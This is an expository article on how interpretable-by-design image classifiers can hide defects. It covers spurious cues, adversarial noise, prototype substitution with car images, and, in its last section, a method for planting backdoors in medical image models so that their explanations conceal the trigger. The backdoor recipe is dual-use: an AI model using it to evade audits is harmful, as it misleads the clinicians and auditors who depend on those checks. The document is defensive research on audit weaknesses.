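# Defects that interpretable-by-design models fail to reveal

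## What interpretable-by-design models are meant to show

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine learning model whose architecture forces every prediction through parts that people can, at least in principle, read. Those parts may be scores for named properties of the input, comparisons with stored examples, or a handful of numbers instead of the thousands other models use. An ordinary neural network has no such constraint, so anyone who wants to know how it reached a decision has to analyze it after training. This is called post hoc analysis, and it might produce, for instance, a heat map of the pixels that influenced the decision or a simpler model that imitates the network.

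Much of the interest in these models comes from medicine and criminal justice, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026) surveys more than 100 works on one family of these models and lists easier debugging among that family's main advantages. When a prediction is wrong, an engineer can check whether the fault lies in the intermediate scores or in the step from those scores to the answer. Engineers would therefore expect a defect in the model to show. Researchers have tested this expectation on models with known defects, and it has often failed.

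### One bird, three kinds of model

The image models at issue share a common form:

prediction = head(interpretable layer(encoder(input)))

The encoder is a deep network that turns the pixels into a long list of internal numbers. The interpretable layer condenses these into quantities that a person is supposed to understand, and the classification head, usually a weighted sum for each class, turns those quantities into a label. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses this three-stage notation for several designs. Knab and colleagues divide their models the same way and add that the first two stages are typically large deep networks, while only the head must be simple. They call this "selective interpretability".

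One example task is to classify a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker as one of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs.

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the interpretable layer holds named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one on 112 yes-or-no bird attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. For the woodpecker, a reader sees 112 scores and the weights that lead from them to each species. The reader can also intervene by overwriting a wrong score to see whether the predicted species changes. When Koh and colleagues trained all the stages together, the model misnamed 19.9% of the test birds, slightly more than the 17.5% misnamed by a comparable network trained without concepts. It got 3.1% of the individual attributes wrong.

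A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. Its encoder turns a bird photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with a list of numbers at each position. The model also stores ten prototypes per species. During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the internal numbers of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that this patch can serve as the prototype's picture. To classify a new bird, the model computes the distance d between each prototype and every grid position, converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where the constant ε keeps the value finite, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. In the paper's woodpecker example, the bird's head matched a stored woodpecker head with a similarity of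 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with 4.392. The classification head weights and adds these values for each species, and the model chooses the species with the largest total. The reader sees pairs of image patches with a number beside each pair.

A sparse model forces most weights, or most inputs to a decision, to zero. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) cuts the 2,048 final features of an image network to 50 and lets each species depend on about five of them. Accuracy on the birds fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. A successor, *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), gives every class exactly five features with a weight of 1 each, so the woodpecker's total is the sum of five numbers. The reader can view each feature as a heat map on the bird. The features have no names during training, but researchers compare them afterwards with attributes such as "red wing",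 and some match.

### The claim that flaws should be visible

The best-known argument for such models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of the creators of ProtoPNet. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) criticizes the usual way of explaining a black box, her term for a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The usual explanation is a second model that approximates the first. Rudin argues that if the second model matched the first completely, nobody would need the first, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

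An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the model's output. Matching the model's predictions is not enough to make an explanation faithful. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the first model never used.

An interpretable model does not rely on a second model, which could be wrong, to explain its predictions. Rudin writes that the explanations given by prototype networks "are the actual computations of the model". She concludes from this that if equally accurate interpretable models replaced every black box, people would find flaws in models and data that they could not see before. Her example is a network for detecting pneumonia that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which reflects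 the equipment used and not the patient's lungs. She holds that this problem would never have gone unnoticed if the developers had used an interpretable model, or even a post hoc explanation. In its strongest form, the claim is that any flaw in the computation must appear in the explanation, because the two are the same.

This is persuasive for her main example, a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years. The list predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors. The model fits in four lines, and its column headings describe its inputs fairly accurately. A judge can see at once that it does not use the seriousness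 of the current charge.

Even models this small have limitations. *No silver bullet* argues that people who read a decision tree or a rule list by eye can end up with explanations full of conditions that made no difference, and that software should compute exact explanations instead. A rule list also cannot show that a clerk entered the number of priors wrongly. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* treats sparse regressions and short rule lists as the standard transparent models, but says that many real problems do not fit into them.

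Photographs are one such problem. Rudin herself says that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability and that sparsity over pixels makes no sense. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype networks, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but the third is an assumption, one that the argument for the rule list does not need.

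Chen and colleagues write that a high similarity score means some patch of the image lies close to the prototype in the encoder's internal space, and that the patch therefore contains a similar concept. The closeness is true by construction, but the similar concept follows only if the encoder places patches near one another for reasons a person would recognise. Baniecki and Biecek later obtained a counterexample, an accurate bird classifier whose prototypes were parts of cars. Rudin's argument covers the whole route from input to answer in a rule list, but in a deep model it covers only the steps from the interpretable layer to the label and leaves out the encoder, which does most of the computation.

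The literature does not always distinguish facts about a model's weights from interpretations of its features. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe *QPM* as offering "built-in faithful global explanations", and illustrate this with a model that tells a Rottweiler from a Doberman exclusively by the head. The two classes do differ in a single feature in the model's weights, but the claim that this feature stands for the head is an interpretation of where it responds in the pictures.

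### Planted defects and ordinary ones

A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it. The usual example is a pneumonia network that, according to *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies*, performed very well until researchers tried it on data from elsewhere, when its performance collapsed. It had come to depend on traces of a particular X-ray machine that an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. The network learned this cue in ordinary training because it helped predict the label, without anyone planting it on purpose.

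Koh and colleagues deliberately created a cue of this kind. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared against one type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds among species for the test. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the jointly trained CBM 48.2%. The concepts gave some protection because several species share each concept, which weakens the link between concept and background. But the CBM's average error on the concepts was only 6.9%, and few people would guess from that figure that it misclassified nearly half the birds.

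A backdoor is behaviour that somebody plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek plant theirs by continuing to train a finished model on its original images together with copies that carry a small patch and the opposite label. They measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs whose prediction changes as the attacker intended. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without a trigger, should barely change, or a routine test would reveal the attack.

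Planted defects and defects that arise in ordinary training support different conclusions. Experimenters who plant a defect know for certain what is wrong with the model and can check whether the explanation shows it. A single case where it doesn't proves that the design can hide a fault. It is little evidence of how often this happens without an attacker, particularly if the attacker trained the model to keep its explanations looking normal, which ordinary training does not obviously encourage. Defects from ordinary training are better evidence of what users will encounter, but researchers first have to establish that they exist, often with the same sort of tools whose reliability is in doubt. The line between the two kinds is not sharp. Baniecki and Biecek point out that medical images already contain accidental features that could serve as triggers.

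### Where a defect can sit

A defect can be in the encoder. Suppose a patch in the corner of the woodpecker photograph shifts the internal numbers, and the interpretable layer and the head then process those numbers correctly. The reader sees the scores that determined the answer, but not what produced them.

A defect can also be in the numerical values of the interpretable layer. A concept score is a decimal number, though people read it as a yes or a no. The difference between 0.91 and 0.97 can carry information about the species that the concept's true value does not contain, which researchers call leakage. Joint training allows leakage because, as Koh and colleagues note, it lets the model modify the concepts to predict the species better.

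Another possible defect is a gap between a unit's name and what the unit responds to. The bird labels in Koh and colleagues' experiment show how easily this could happen. To remove noise, they assigned attributes by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing", even one whose wing is out of the picture. A model can predict the label correctly for that photograph only by recognising the crow from something else. Prototype and sparse models have a similar problem. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues criticise PIP-Net, a later prototype network, because many of its features connect to a single class and so detect the whole class where a reader would expect them to detect a part. Accuracy figures may not reveal the gap. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations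 can still score well on concepts if the validation data have the same skew.

Finally, a defect can bypass the interpretable layer. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and Koh and colleagues discuss adding a direct connection from the input to the label to compensate. Overwriting a concept then no longer isolates its effect, since the direct connection may carry the same concept. An explanation could be right about all 112 attributes and still omit what the direct connection contributed to the decision.

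### Three ways for a defect to go undetected

A defect may be reported as "undetected" because nobody looked for it. A hospital that checks only the accuracy of its pneumonia model will miss the word "portable", however plainly an explanation displays it. Rudin's argument is strongest here, and the fault lies more with the users than with the design.

It can also mean that people looked at the explanation and missed what was there. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) showed crowd workers five of the features that an image model used for an unnamed class, and asked which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. The workers chose correctly 63% of the time when the model had a sparse last layer and 36% when it had an ordinary one, where guessing would give 33%. Sparsity helped, but more than a third of the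 answers for the sparse model were still wrong. The task did not involve finding defects, which may well be harder. Baniecki and Biecek also warn of visual confirmation bias, in which people who see two patches side by side tend to find a resemblance, whether or not it affected the score. Clearer displays and more practised readers might reduce such misses.

The remaining possibility is that the explanation did not contain the defect, so no reader could have found it there. Someone would have to examine the encoder or test the model on inputs chosen to expose the defect, which the transparent design was supposed to make unnecessary.

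## A bird classifier that explains itself with parts of cars

The bird classifier whose prototypes are parts of cars is a modified version of ProtoViT. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) proposed this prototype network as an improvement on ProtoPNet. Ma and Donnelly's group includes Rudin and Chaofan Chen, two of ProtoPNet's creators. Baniecki and Biecek changed the step in building ProtoViT that gives each prototype its picture, and two of the three versions they tested still recognised birds almost as well as the original.

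ProtoViT's encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. A prototype is a set of up to four such lists that together should represent one feature, such as a bird's feet. The model compares each list with the closest token in a new photograph by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It then adds the similarities, so a prototype with four lists scores between −4 and 4. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, so the classification head receives 2,000 sums, which it weights separately for each species.

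### How a prototype gets its picture

At the start of training, a prototype is a set of numbers that the algorithm adjusts together with the encoder, and it doesn't correspond to any photograph. The training objective pulls patches from a species towards that species' prototypes and pushes patches from other species away. Later, as in ProtoPNet, prototype projection overwrites each prototype with the encoder's numbers for the nearest patches in a training photograph of the same species. The algorithm then freezes everything except the head and retrains the head to suit the new prototypes.

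Ma and colleagues consider projection essential. Without it or something like it, they write, prototypes are "just arbitrary learned tensors in the latent space of the network", meaning numbers with no clear interpretation. They therefore do not count ProtoPFormer, a rival network, as inherently interpretable, since its designers left projection out because it lowered their accuracy. Ma and colleagues also cite a theorem from the ProtoPNet paper, according to which projection is unlikely to change the model's performance if it moves the prototypes only slightly.

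After projection, the stored numbers are exactly the numbers the encoder produces for the patch in the picture. This would also be true if the patch came from a photograph of something other than a bird.

### Replacing the birds with cars

Baniecki and Biecek acted as someone with full access to the model and its data. They first trained ProtoViT normally on the CUB birds. Then they passed a different collection of images through the trained encoder and recorded how well each image matched each of the 2,000 prototypes. They replaced each prototype with the tokens of its best match in the collection, then retrained the head on the birds.

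They did this with three encoders, DeiT-Tiny, DeiT-Small and CaiT-XXS-24, and repeated each experiment five times. One replacement collection was the 8,144 training images of Stanford Cars, a standard set of car photographs. The other held 2,044 photographs of 13 kinds of bird they had not found in CUB, such as the king penguin and the bald eagle.

For comparison, they also tried a simpler method, training ProtoViT as usual but using the other collection for the projection step. ProtoViT takes each prototype's picture only from images of that prototype's class, so they assigned each car to a bird species at random. The table gives the percentage of CUB test birds that each version classified correctly.

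| Encoder | CUB birds as prototypes | Unseen species, simple method | Unseen species, substitution | Cars, simple method | Cars, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 68.6 | 77.8 |

With the CaiT encoder, substituting cars lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 85.7%, almost the same as the 85.8% that Ma and colleagues had published for this encoder with bird prototypes. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points with DeiT-Small and by 6.7 with DeiT-Tiny, the smallest of the three. The simple method did much worse with cars, losing between 9 and 16 points, and Baniecki and Biecek suggest that this may be why the weakness had gone unnoticed. The random assignment probably accounts for part of the difference, since it limits each prototype to about 40 cars, while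 substitution searches all 8,144.

Prototypes taken from cars also worked about as well as those taken from other birds. The two kinds gave 85.7% and 85.6% with CaiT, and 83.6% and 84.2% with DeiT-Small. Only DeiT-Tiny did noticeably better with bird prototypes. The comparison somewhat favours the cars, because there were four times as many car images to search, but what the images showed evidently mattered little.

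Retraining the head is part of the explanation. The encoder had already learned to separate the bird species, and substitution leaves it unchanged. Just as distances to enough landmarks fix a position on a map, whatever the landmarks are, 2,000 similarities to fixed points can give the head a great deal of information about where a photograph lies in the encoder's internal space, even if those points come from car doors. The head only has to learn which pattern of similarities goes with which species, and it has 400,000 weights to do so. Baniecki and Biecek call for separating the influence of the prototypes' meaning from that of the head's weights. Their comparison does not include random vectors as prototypes, a test that would show whether the car pictures contribute anything beyond being points in the space.

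### What the encoder treats as similar

In one of Baniecki and Biecek's examples, the DeiT-Small version correctly identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye matched a car headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. It recognised lazuli buntings by matching their blue parts to a blue part of a car. A prototype that responds to black wings received a picture of a black car door, and one that responds to bellies received a headlight. Some of these pairs share a colour or a round shape, but others have no obvious resemblance. Baniecki and Biecek warn that interpreting these pairs means guessing what the model has learned, even when the prototypes are birds.

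The pairs can look odd because training rewards an encoder for telling species apart, so it can use any property that helps, even one a person would not notice. *This looks like what?* points out that even when a match looks sensible, the score does not show whether colour or shape produced it.

Researchers had found years earlier that similarity inside the encoder can differ from the similarity people see. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) examined models that compute a weighted sum of interpretable features. The proposal for such models required the weights to stay nearly constant under small changes in the features, so that similar inputs would receive similar explanations. One of the models, PrototypeDL, compares images of digits with 15 prototypes and meets this requirement perfectly, because its weights are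 the same for every image. But the requirement does not constrain the encoder, so Zheng and colleagues could change an image's distances to the prototypes by altering its pixels within a set limit. In one case, the distance between an image of a 2 and a prototype of a 2 rose from 0.23 to 1.29. The nearest prototype was now a 0, at 0.94, but the model still classified the image as a 2.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) ran two tests on ProtoPNet itself. They reasoned that its explanations make sense only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They trained three ProtoPNets on CUB and tried to break this condition in both directions.

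The first attack added noise too faint for people to see, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head had matched the head of the bird in the photograph. After the noise was added, it matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score. The model still classified all the altered images correctly.

The second experiment used ordinary image compression instead of specially designed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. Because only some species' photographs were compressed, compression became a spurious cue. They then gave the trained models test photographs of the compressed species, with and without compression. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but the similarity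 scores were high for the compressed version and dropped sharply for the original. The explanation showed a bird part beside a similar bird part, with no indication that compression had contributed to the score.

This experiment is stronger evidence about hidden defects than the car experiment. Although the researchers planted the cue in the data, the models learned it in ordinary training, and nobody manipulated the explanations to conceal it. Hoffmann and colleagues report that data augmentation and training on adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the model, made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate, and they do not conclude that prototypes are useless.

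### Whether a reader would notice

The bird classifier in the car experiment still gets most of its predictions right, so the failure lies in its explanation. That explanation meets Rudin's standard, because the model does compare the auklet's eye with the encoded headlight and add the result to a total. But a high score in that comparison doesn't establish that the eye looks like the headlight.

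The experiment also does not prove that the pictures in an unmodified ProtoViT are meaningless. Training draws its prototypes close to patches of birds, so a bird patch is probably closer to the learned numbers than a car patch is. An auditor would need a copy of the prototypes from before projection to measure how far each one moved, because the finished model's stored numbers match the picture exactly, whether it shows a bird or a car. A model can have high accuracy and a correctly executed projection and still show absurd pictures, so neither is good evidence that sensible-looking pictures mean what they seem to mean.

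Car prototypes are a crude way to deceive someone, because anybody who opens the full images will see cars. Baniecki and Biecek say the manipulation might be hard to discover when the display contains only small patches, and a plain orange or black square could come from either a car or a bird. Patches from the unseen bird species would be a better disguise because they show real feathers and beaks. Hoffmann and colleagues thought people would easily spot flawed explanations of bird photographs, and were more worried about medical images, which are harder for people to judge by eye.

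Baniecki and Biecek blame visual confirmation bias for people's trust in matched patches. They did not test their models on people and rely here on earlier work, mainly *HIVE*, for which Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones, so the explanations helped only a little. With Grad-CAM, a post hoc method that draws a heat map over the image, they accepted 67.2% of the incorrect predictions, so the prototypes did better on this measure.

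The order reversed, with Grad-CAM ahead of ProtoPNet, when participants had to pick the correct prediction out of four, each with its own explanation. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 54.5% with ProtoPNet, compared with 25% for guessing.

These figures measure whether people believed the predictions, not whether they believed the patches matched. Kim and colleagues separately asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, a prototype network arranged as a decision tree, the correlation between human ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, practically zero. For ProtoPNet they found no statistically significant relation, but this is weaker evidence because a study of this size could miss a moderate one.

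Researchers who work on prototype networks have also criticized the study. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities that people judge very differently. It also objects that HIVE hides the similarity values and sorts the prototypes by class, contrary to how many of these models work. Kim and colleagues did simplify the display after pilot studies, because a full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their source images, heat maps, scores and weights. The full display might have helped participants, or it might have overwhelmed them. Either way, HIVE shows that people often accept a wrong prediction that comes with plausible matches. No one has tested whether they would accept a headlight as a match for an eye.

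### Attempts to tie prototypes to object parts

Ma and colleagues, who designed ProtoViT, had offered evidence that its prototypes have consistent meanings. They inspected the nearest image patches for a number of prototypes and found that each prototype responded to one recognisable feature, such as the black face of a common yellowthroat. They also asked ten college participants with some background in machine learning to rate how well they understood the explanations and how confident they were. ProtoViT had the highest average score, 13.42 out of 16. But these ratings measure how clear an explanation feels, which confirmation bias would inflate. In HIVE, participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after seeing how they had performed.

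A more objective test used noise designed to move the places where prototypes match. The strength of ProtoViT's matches changed by 2.9%, compared with 23.7% for ProtoPNet. The two models differed much less on the measure of location, at 21.7% and 24.0%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a vision transformer mixes information from the whole image into every token, so the displayed patch may not be the only source of evidence. They add that deep convolutional networks have the same problem. They also covered the region that a prototype had matched and checked where it responded next. They considered the new matches reasonable, for example when a prototype for a red belly moved to a red back, but a prototype that mostly detects red would also be expected to do this.

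The explanations were still useful. While reviewing the model's errors, Ma and colleagues found a bird labelled as a summer tanager that the model had classified as a scarlet tanager. The bird had black wings, which summer tanagers do not have, so the label was probably wrong.

Later designers have tried to make each prototype correspond to a definite part of the object. LucidPPN (Pach and colleagues, 2025) separates colour from other visual features and uses a second network to divide the bird into parts. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives every species five fixed slots, without a second network, and makes the slots compete for each position in the image so that they settle on different regions. Each slot contributes only its strongest position, which is displayed as the evidence. On the CUB birds, OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for an ordinary network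 with the same encoder.

Carretero and colleagues measured two properties on the birds, for which CUB provides annotated body parts. Consistency is high when a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs of its species, and stability is high when random noise does not change that part. OPAL scored 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability, compared with 28.3 and 56.7 for ProtoPNet and 71.2 and 66.3 for LucidPPN. When the researchers removed both the competition between slots and the restriction to the strongest position, OPAL's consistency fell to 40.3, while its accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%. Like the car experiment, this shows that accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the explanations.

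These scores are an improvement, but they would not detect the car substitution. Consistency depends only on where a prototype lands on the test bird, not on what the prototype's own picture shows. A headlight that always matched the auklet's eye would count as consistent. The stability test uses random noise, which is usually much less disruptive than the targeted noise that moved a head prototype to a stomach. Neither score shows whether the encoder responded to the body part's colour, its shape or traces of compression.

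Neither OPAL nor PIP-Net has a projection step, so neither has stored pictures to replace, although Baniecki and Biecek planted a backdoor in PIP-Net by other means. Designers disagree about what a model loses without projection. By Ma and colleagues' standard, a prototype without projection or a similar mechanism has no well-defined picture, and the example patches shown beside it cannot explain the model's reasoning. The car experiment makes it hard to argue that projection would provide that explanation.

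Other proposals draw the meaning of prototypes from other sources. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) obtains distinct parts by clustering the internal numbers of foundation models (large networks trained on broad collections of images). It reports better interpretability than earlier ProtoPNets, but a reader has to trust that the foundation model groups patches as a person would. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) criticises prototype networks for relying entirely on the encoder's internal space, and proposes grounding named concepts in visual evidence that people can check. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that mixes several features.

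*This looks like what?* recommends changing one property of the input, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. It argues that this test is faithful to the model, whereas a description of the match written by a separate language model may not be. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a similar test by comparing photographs with and without compression, and the drop in scores revealed a cue that the matched patches had not shown.

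## A medical image model whose explanation omits the backdoor trigger

Replacing ProtoViT's bird prototypes with car parts ruined its explanations but left most of its predictions intact. In a second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek attacked the predictions instead. They planted a backdoor in PIP-Net, a prototype network with no stored prototypes for an attacker to replace. The backdoor changes a medical diagnosis when a small patch appears in a corner of the image, and they trained the model so that its explanation would not point to the patch.

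### How PIP-Net scores an image

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed *PIP-Net* to close the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues had found in ProtoPNet between what an encoder treats as similar and what people see as similar. PIP-Net's encoder lays a grid over the image and computes one number for each prototype at every position. The softmax function turns the numbers at each position into shares that add up to 1, so the prototypes compete for the position, and ideally one of them takes almost all of it. For each prototype, the model keeps only the largest share from anywhere in the image. This presence score runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present).

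For each class, the head multiplies each presence score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class. Training pushes most weights to zero. In a version trained on the CUB bird images, more than 99% of the weights were zero, and about four prototypes supported the predicted species in a typical explanation.

Nauta and colleagues compare this to a scoring sheet. Suppose a model for skin lesions gives a ragged edge a presence score of 0.8 and a weight of 5 for "malignant", and an even colour a presence score of 0.7 and a weight of 4 for "benign". Malignant scores 4.0 and benign 2.8, so the model predicts malignant, and a doctor can check the calculation by hand.

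The prototypes get their meaning mainly from a first round of training without labels. The algorithm makes two altered copies of each image, keeping the content recognisable to a person, and rewards the encoder for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. Another reward keeps all the prototypes in use, because the encoder could otherwise assign every patch to a single one. The algorithm then trains the whole model on the labels.

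According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), PIP-Net needs no projection because each prototype is one of the encoder's outputs rather than a stored list of numbers. To show a user what a prototype means, the software searches a collection of images for the patches where that output is highest and typically displays the top ten.

PIP-Net's patches look much more uniform than ProtoPNet's. Nauta and colleagues measured purity, the share of a prototype's ten best patches that contain the same part of the bird. On test images, it averaged 0.93 for PIP-Net with the ConvNeXt encoder and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. They write that "the set of learned prototypes shows the entire reasoning of the model". *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) then applied the model to skin lesions and X-rays, and called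 it promising for medicine. Its prototypes revealed accidental cues there, such as text in the image.

### What the attacker's training rewards

PIP-Net can expose a crude backdoor. If an attacker only trains the model to change its answer when the trigger is present, one of the prototypes may start responding to the trigger, and the explanation then shows a box around it. Baniecki and Biecek designed their training to prevent this.

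The researchers kept an unchanged copy of a normally trained PIP-Net for reference, then continued training the model on clean images with correct labels and triggered images with false ones. The training objective also rewards the model for treating clean images much as the reference copy does, so that its explanations for those images stay similar.

In the disguising version, the objective has another term that rewards the model for assigning the patches of a triggered image to the same prototypes that the reference copy assigned them to in the clean image. PIP-Net's normal training already rewards matching assignments for two versions of an image, so the attacker only has to change which versions are matched.

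The "red herring" version drops this term, so the explanation of a triggered image can shift towards any prototypes that support the false label. A doctor might see several convincing signs of a benign lesion, none of which caused the diagnosis to change.

Other researchers had already built backdoors that were disguised in the heat maps of ordinary networks, but those attacks controlled the explanation only for the class that the model predicted. A doctor may ask why the model did not predict "malignant", and the explanation for that class could still highlight the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek therefore tried to control the explanations for all classes at once.

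The attack has to change the presence scores, because the head always applies the same weights and identical scores would give the same diagnosis. An attacker can only try to keep the change small and away from the trigger. In the skin-lesion example, the trigger might cause one more benign prototype to appear, with a presence score of 0.6 and a weight of 3. The benign total would rise from 2.8 to 4.6, enough to change the diagnosis, while the ragged edge and the even colour stayed on the scoring sheet. In one of Baniecki and Biecek's examples, a single plausible prototype similarly accounts for the new diagnosis.

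A patch in the corner can make a prototype appear somewhere else because deep encoders mix information from across the image, as Ma and colleagues acknowledged. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that ProtoPNet and its descendants draw on the entire image, contrary to what their pictures suggest. Xu-Darme and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity Checks for Patch Visualisation in Prototype-Based Image Classification* that the patches shown by ProtoPNet and ProtoTree do not correctly identify the regions those models use, although other ways of drawing the patches did better. The sum on the scoring sheet can therefore be right, and the box can mark the highest-scoring position, even though the cause of that score lies outside the box.

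### Results on skin lesions and X-rays

Baniecki and Biecek used two public image collections. ISIC 2019 contains close-up photographs of skin lesions, which they divided into benign moles and everything else, labelled "malignant". MURA contains X-rays of bones and joints, labelled normal or abnormal. They attacked PIP-Nets with three different encoders and repeated each experiment three times. Each triggered image had one of four triggers in a randomly chosen corner, which makes the backdoor harder to learn than one with a single patch in a fixed place.

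The table gives average percentages. Each accuracy column shows clean accuracy before and after the attack, and each success column shows the attack success rate.

| Images | Encoder | Accuracy, disguising | Success, disguising | Accuracy, red herring | Success, red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | ResNet-18 | 86.3 → 84.3 | 87.8 | 86.3 → 85.8 | 89.1 |
| ISIC | ResNet-50 | 87.3 → 82.5 | 81.6 | 87.0 → 85.8 | 90.5 |
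| ISIC | ConvNeXt-T | 87.6 → 87.5 | 91.0 | 87.6 → 87.6 | 97.3 |
| MURA | ResNet-18 | 81.2 → 76.7 | 77.1 | 81.2 → 74.8 | 77.9 |
| MURA | ResNet-50 | 82.2 → 76.9 | 74.6 | 82.2 → 79.5 | 84.5 |
| MURA | ConvNeXt-T | 82.6 → 80.2 | 83.6 | 82.6 → 82.2 | 95.8 |

The ConvNeXt model for skin lesions is the most worrying case. The disguising attack changed its answer on 91.0% of triggered images but lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test would show nothing wrong. The ResNet models lost more accuracy, up to 5.3 points with the disguise and 6.4 with the red herring, although the 6.4-point loss varied widely between runs. Someone who had tested the original model might notice such a loss, but a hospital that received only the finished model would have no earlier accuracy figure to compare.

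The disguising attack succeeded less often than the red herring attack in all six pairings of images and encoder, by 0.8 to 12.2 points. Keeping the explanation stable evidently makes it harder to change the label, as one would expect when the explanation determines the label.

ConvNeXt was the easiest encoder to attack, and it had produced much purer prototypes than ResNet-50 in Nauta and colleagues' bird experiments. Two encoders are too few to establish a connection, but the comparison gives no reason to think that purer prototypes protect against a backdoor.

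### How far the explanations moved

Baniecki and Biecek measured changes in the explanations by comparing the original model with the backdoored one, position by position. Their misalignment measure is zero if both models assign every patch wholly to the same prototype, and it grows as the assignments diverge. They always gave the original model the clean image, and gave the backdoored model the clean image for one measurement and the triggered image for the other. The first value measures the drift from the extra training alone, and the ratio between the two shows how much the trigger added.

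Misalignment on triggered images averaged 1.3 times its value on clean images with the disguising attack and 26 times with the red herring. Much of the second average comes from the two ConvNeXt models, whose ratios were about 39 on skin lesions and 88 on X-rays. The ratios for the four ResNet models were between about 4 and 11.

The contrast confirms that the attacker can choose whether the explanation changes. But the disguising attack trains the model to keep this same quantity low, so the low ratio mainly shows that the training worked and doesn't independently test whether the explanation looks normal.

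Misalignment is also not a detection rate, because it adds up differences over the whole grid and does not show whether the few positions that changed were the ones containing the trigger. A single new box around the trigger, which any reader would notice, could produce a smaller total than many boxes drawn elsewhere. Baniecki and Biecek warn against comparing the raw values between datasets and encoders. Computing the measure requires the original model, which the recipient of a backdoored one would not normally have.

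### Why looking through all the prototypes does not help

PIP-Net is small enough to inspect completely. One of the backdoored skin-lesion models used only 70 prototypes, so an auditor could look at the ten best patches for each prototype and the weights connecting it to the two diagnoses. If the prototypes showed the model's entire reasoning, as Nauta and colleagues claim, this inspection would have to reveal the backdoor.

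The software illustrates each prototype with the patches that match it best in the display collection, so it can't show the trigger if no image in that collection contains it. This would be true even of a crude backdoor in which one prototype responded strongly to the trigger. An auditor might see ten patches of ordinary skin beside that prototype and have no way of knowing that a patch containing the trigger would have scored higher than all of them. The purity score has the same limitation, since it also depends on the best-matching patches in a given collection.

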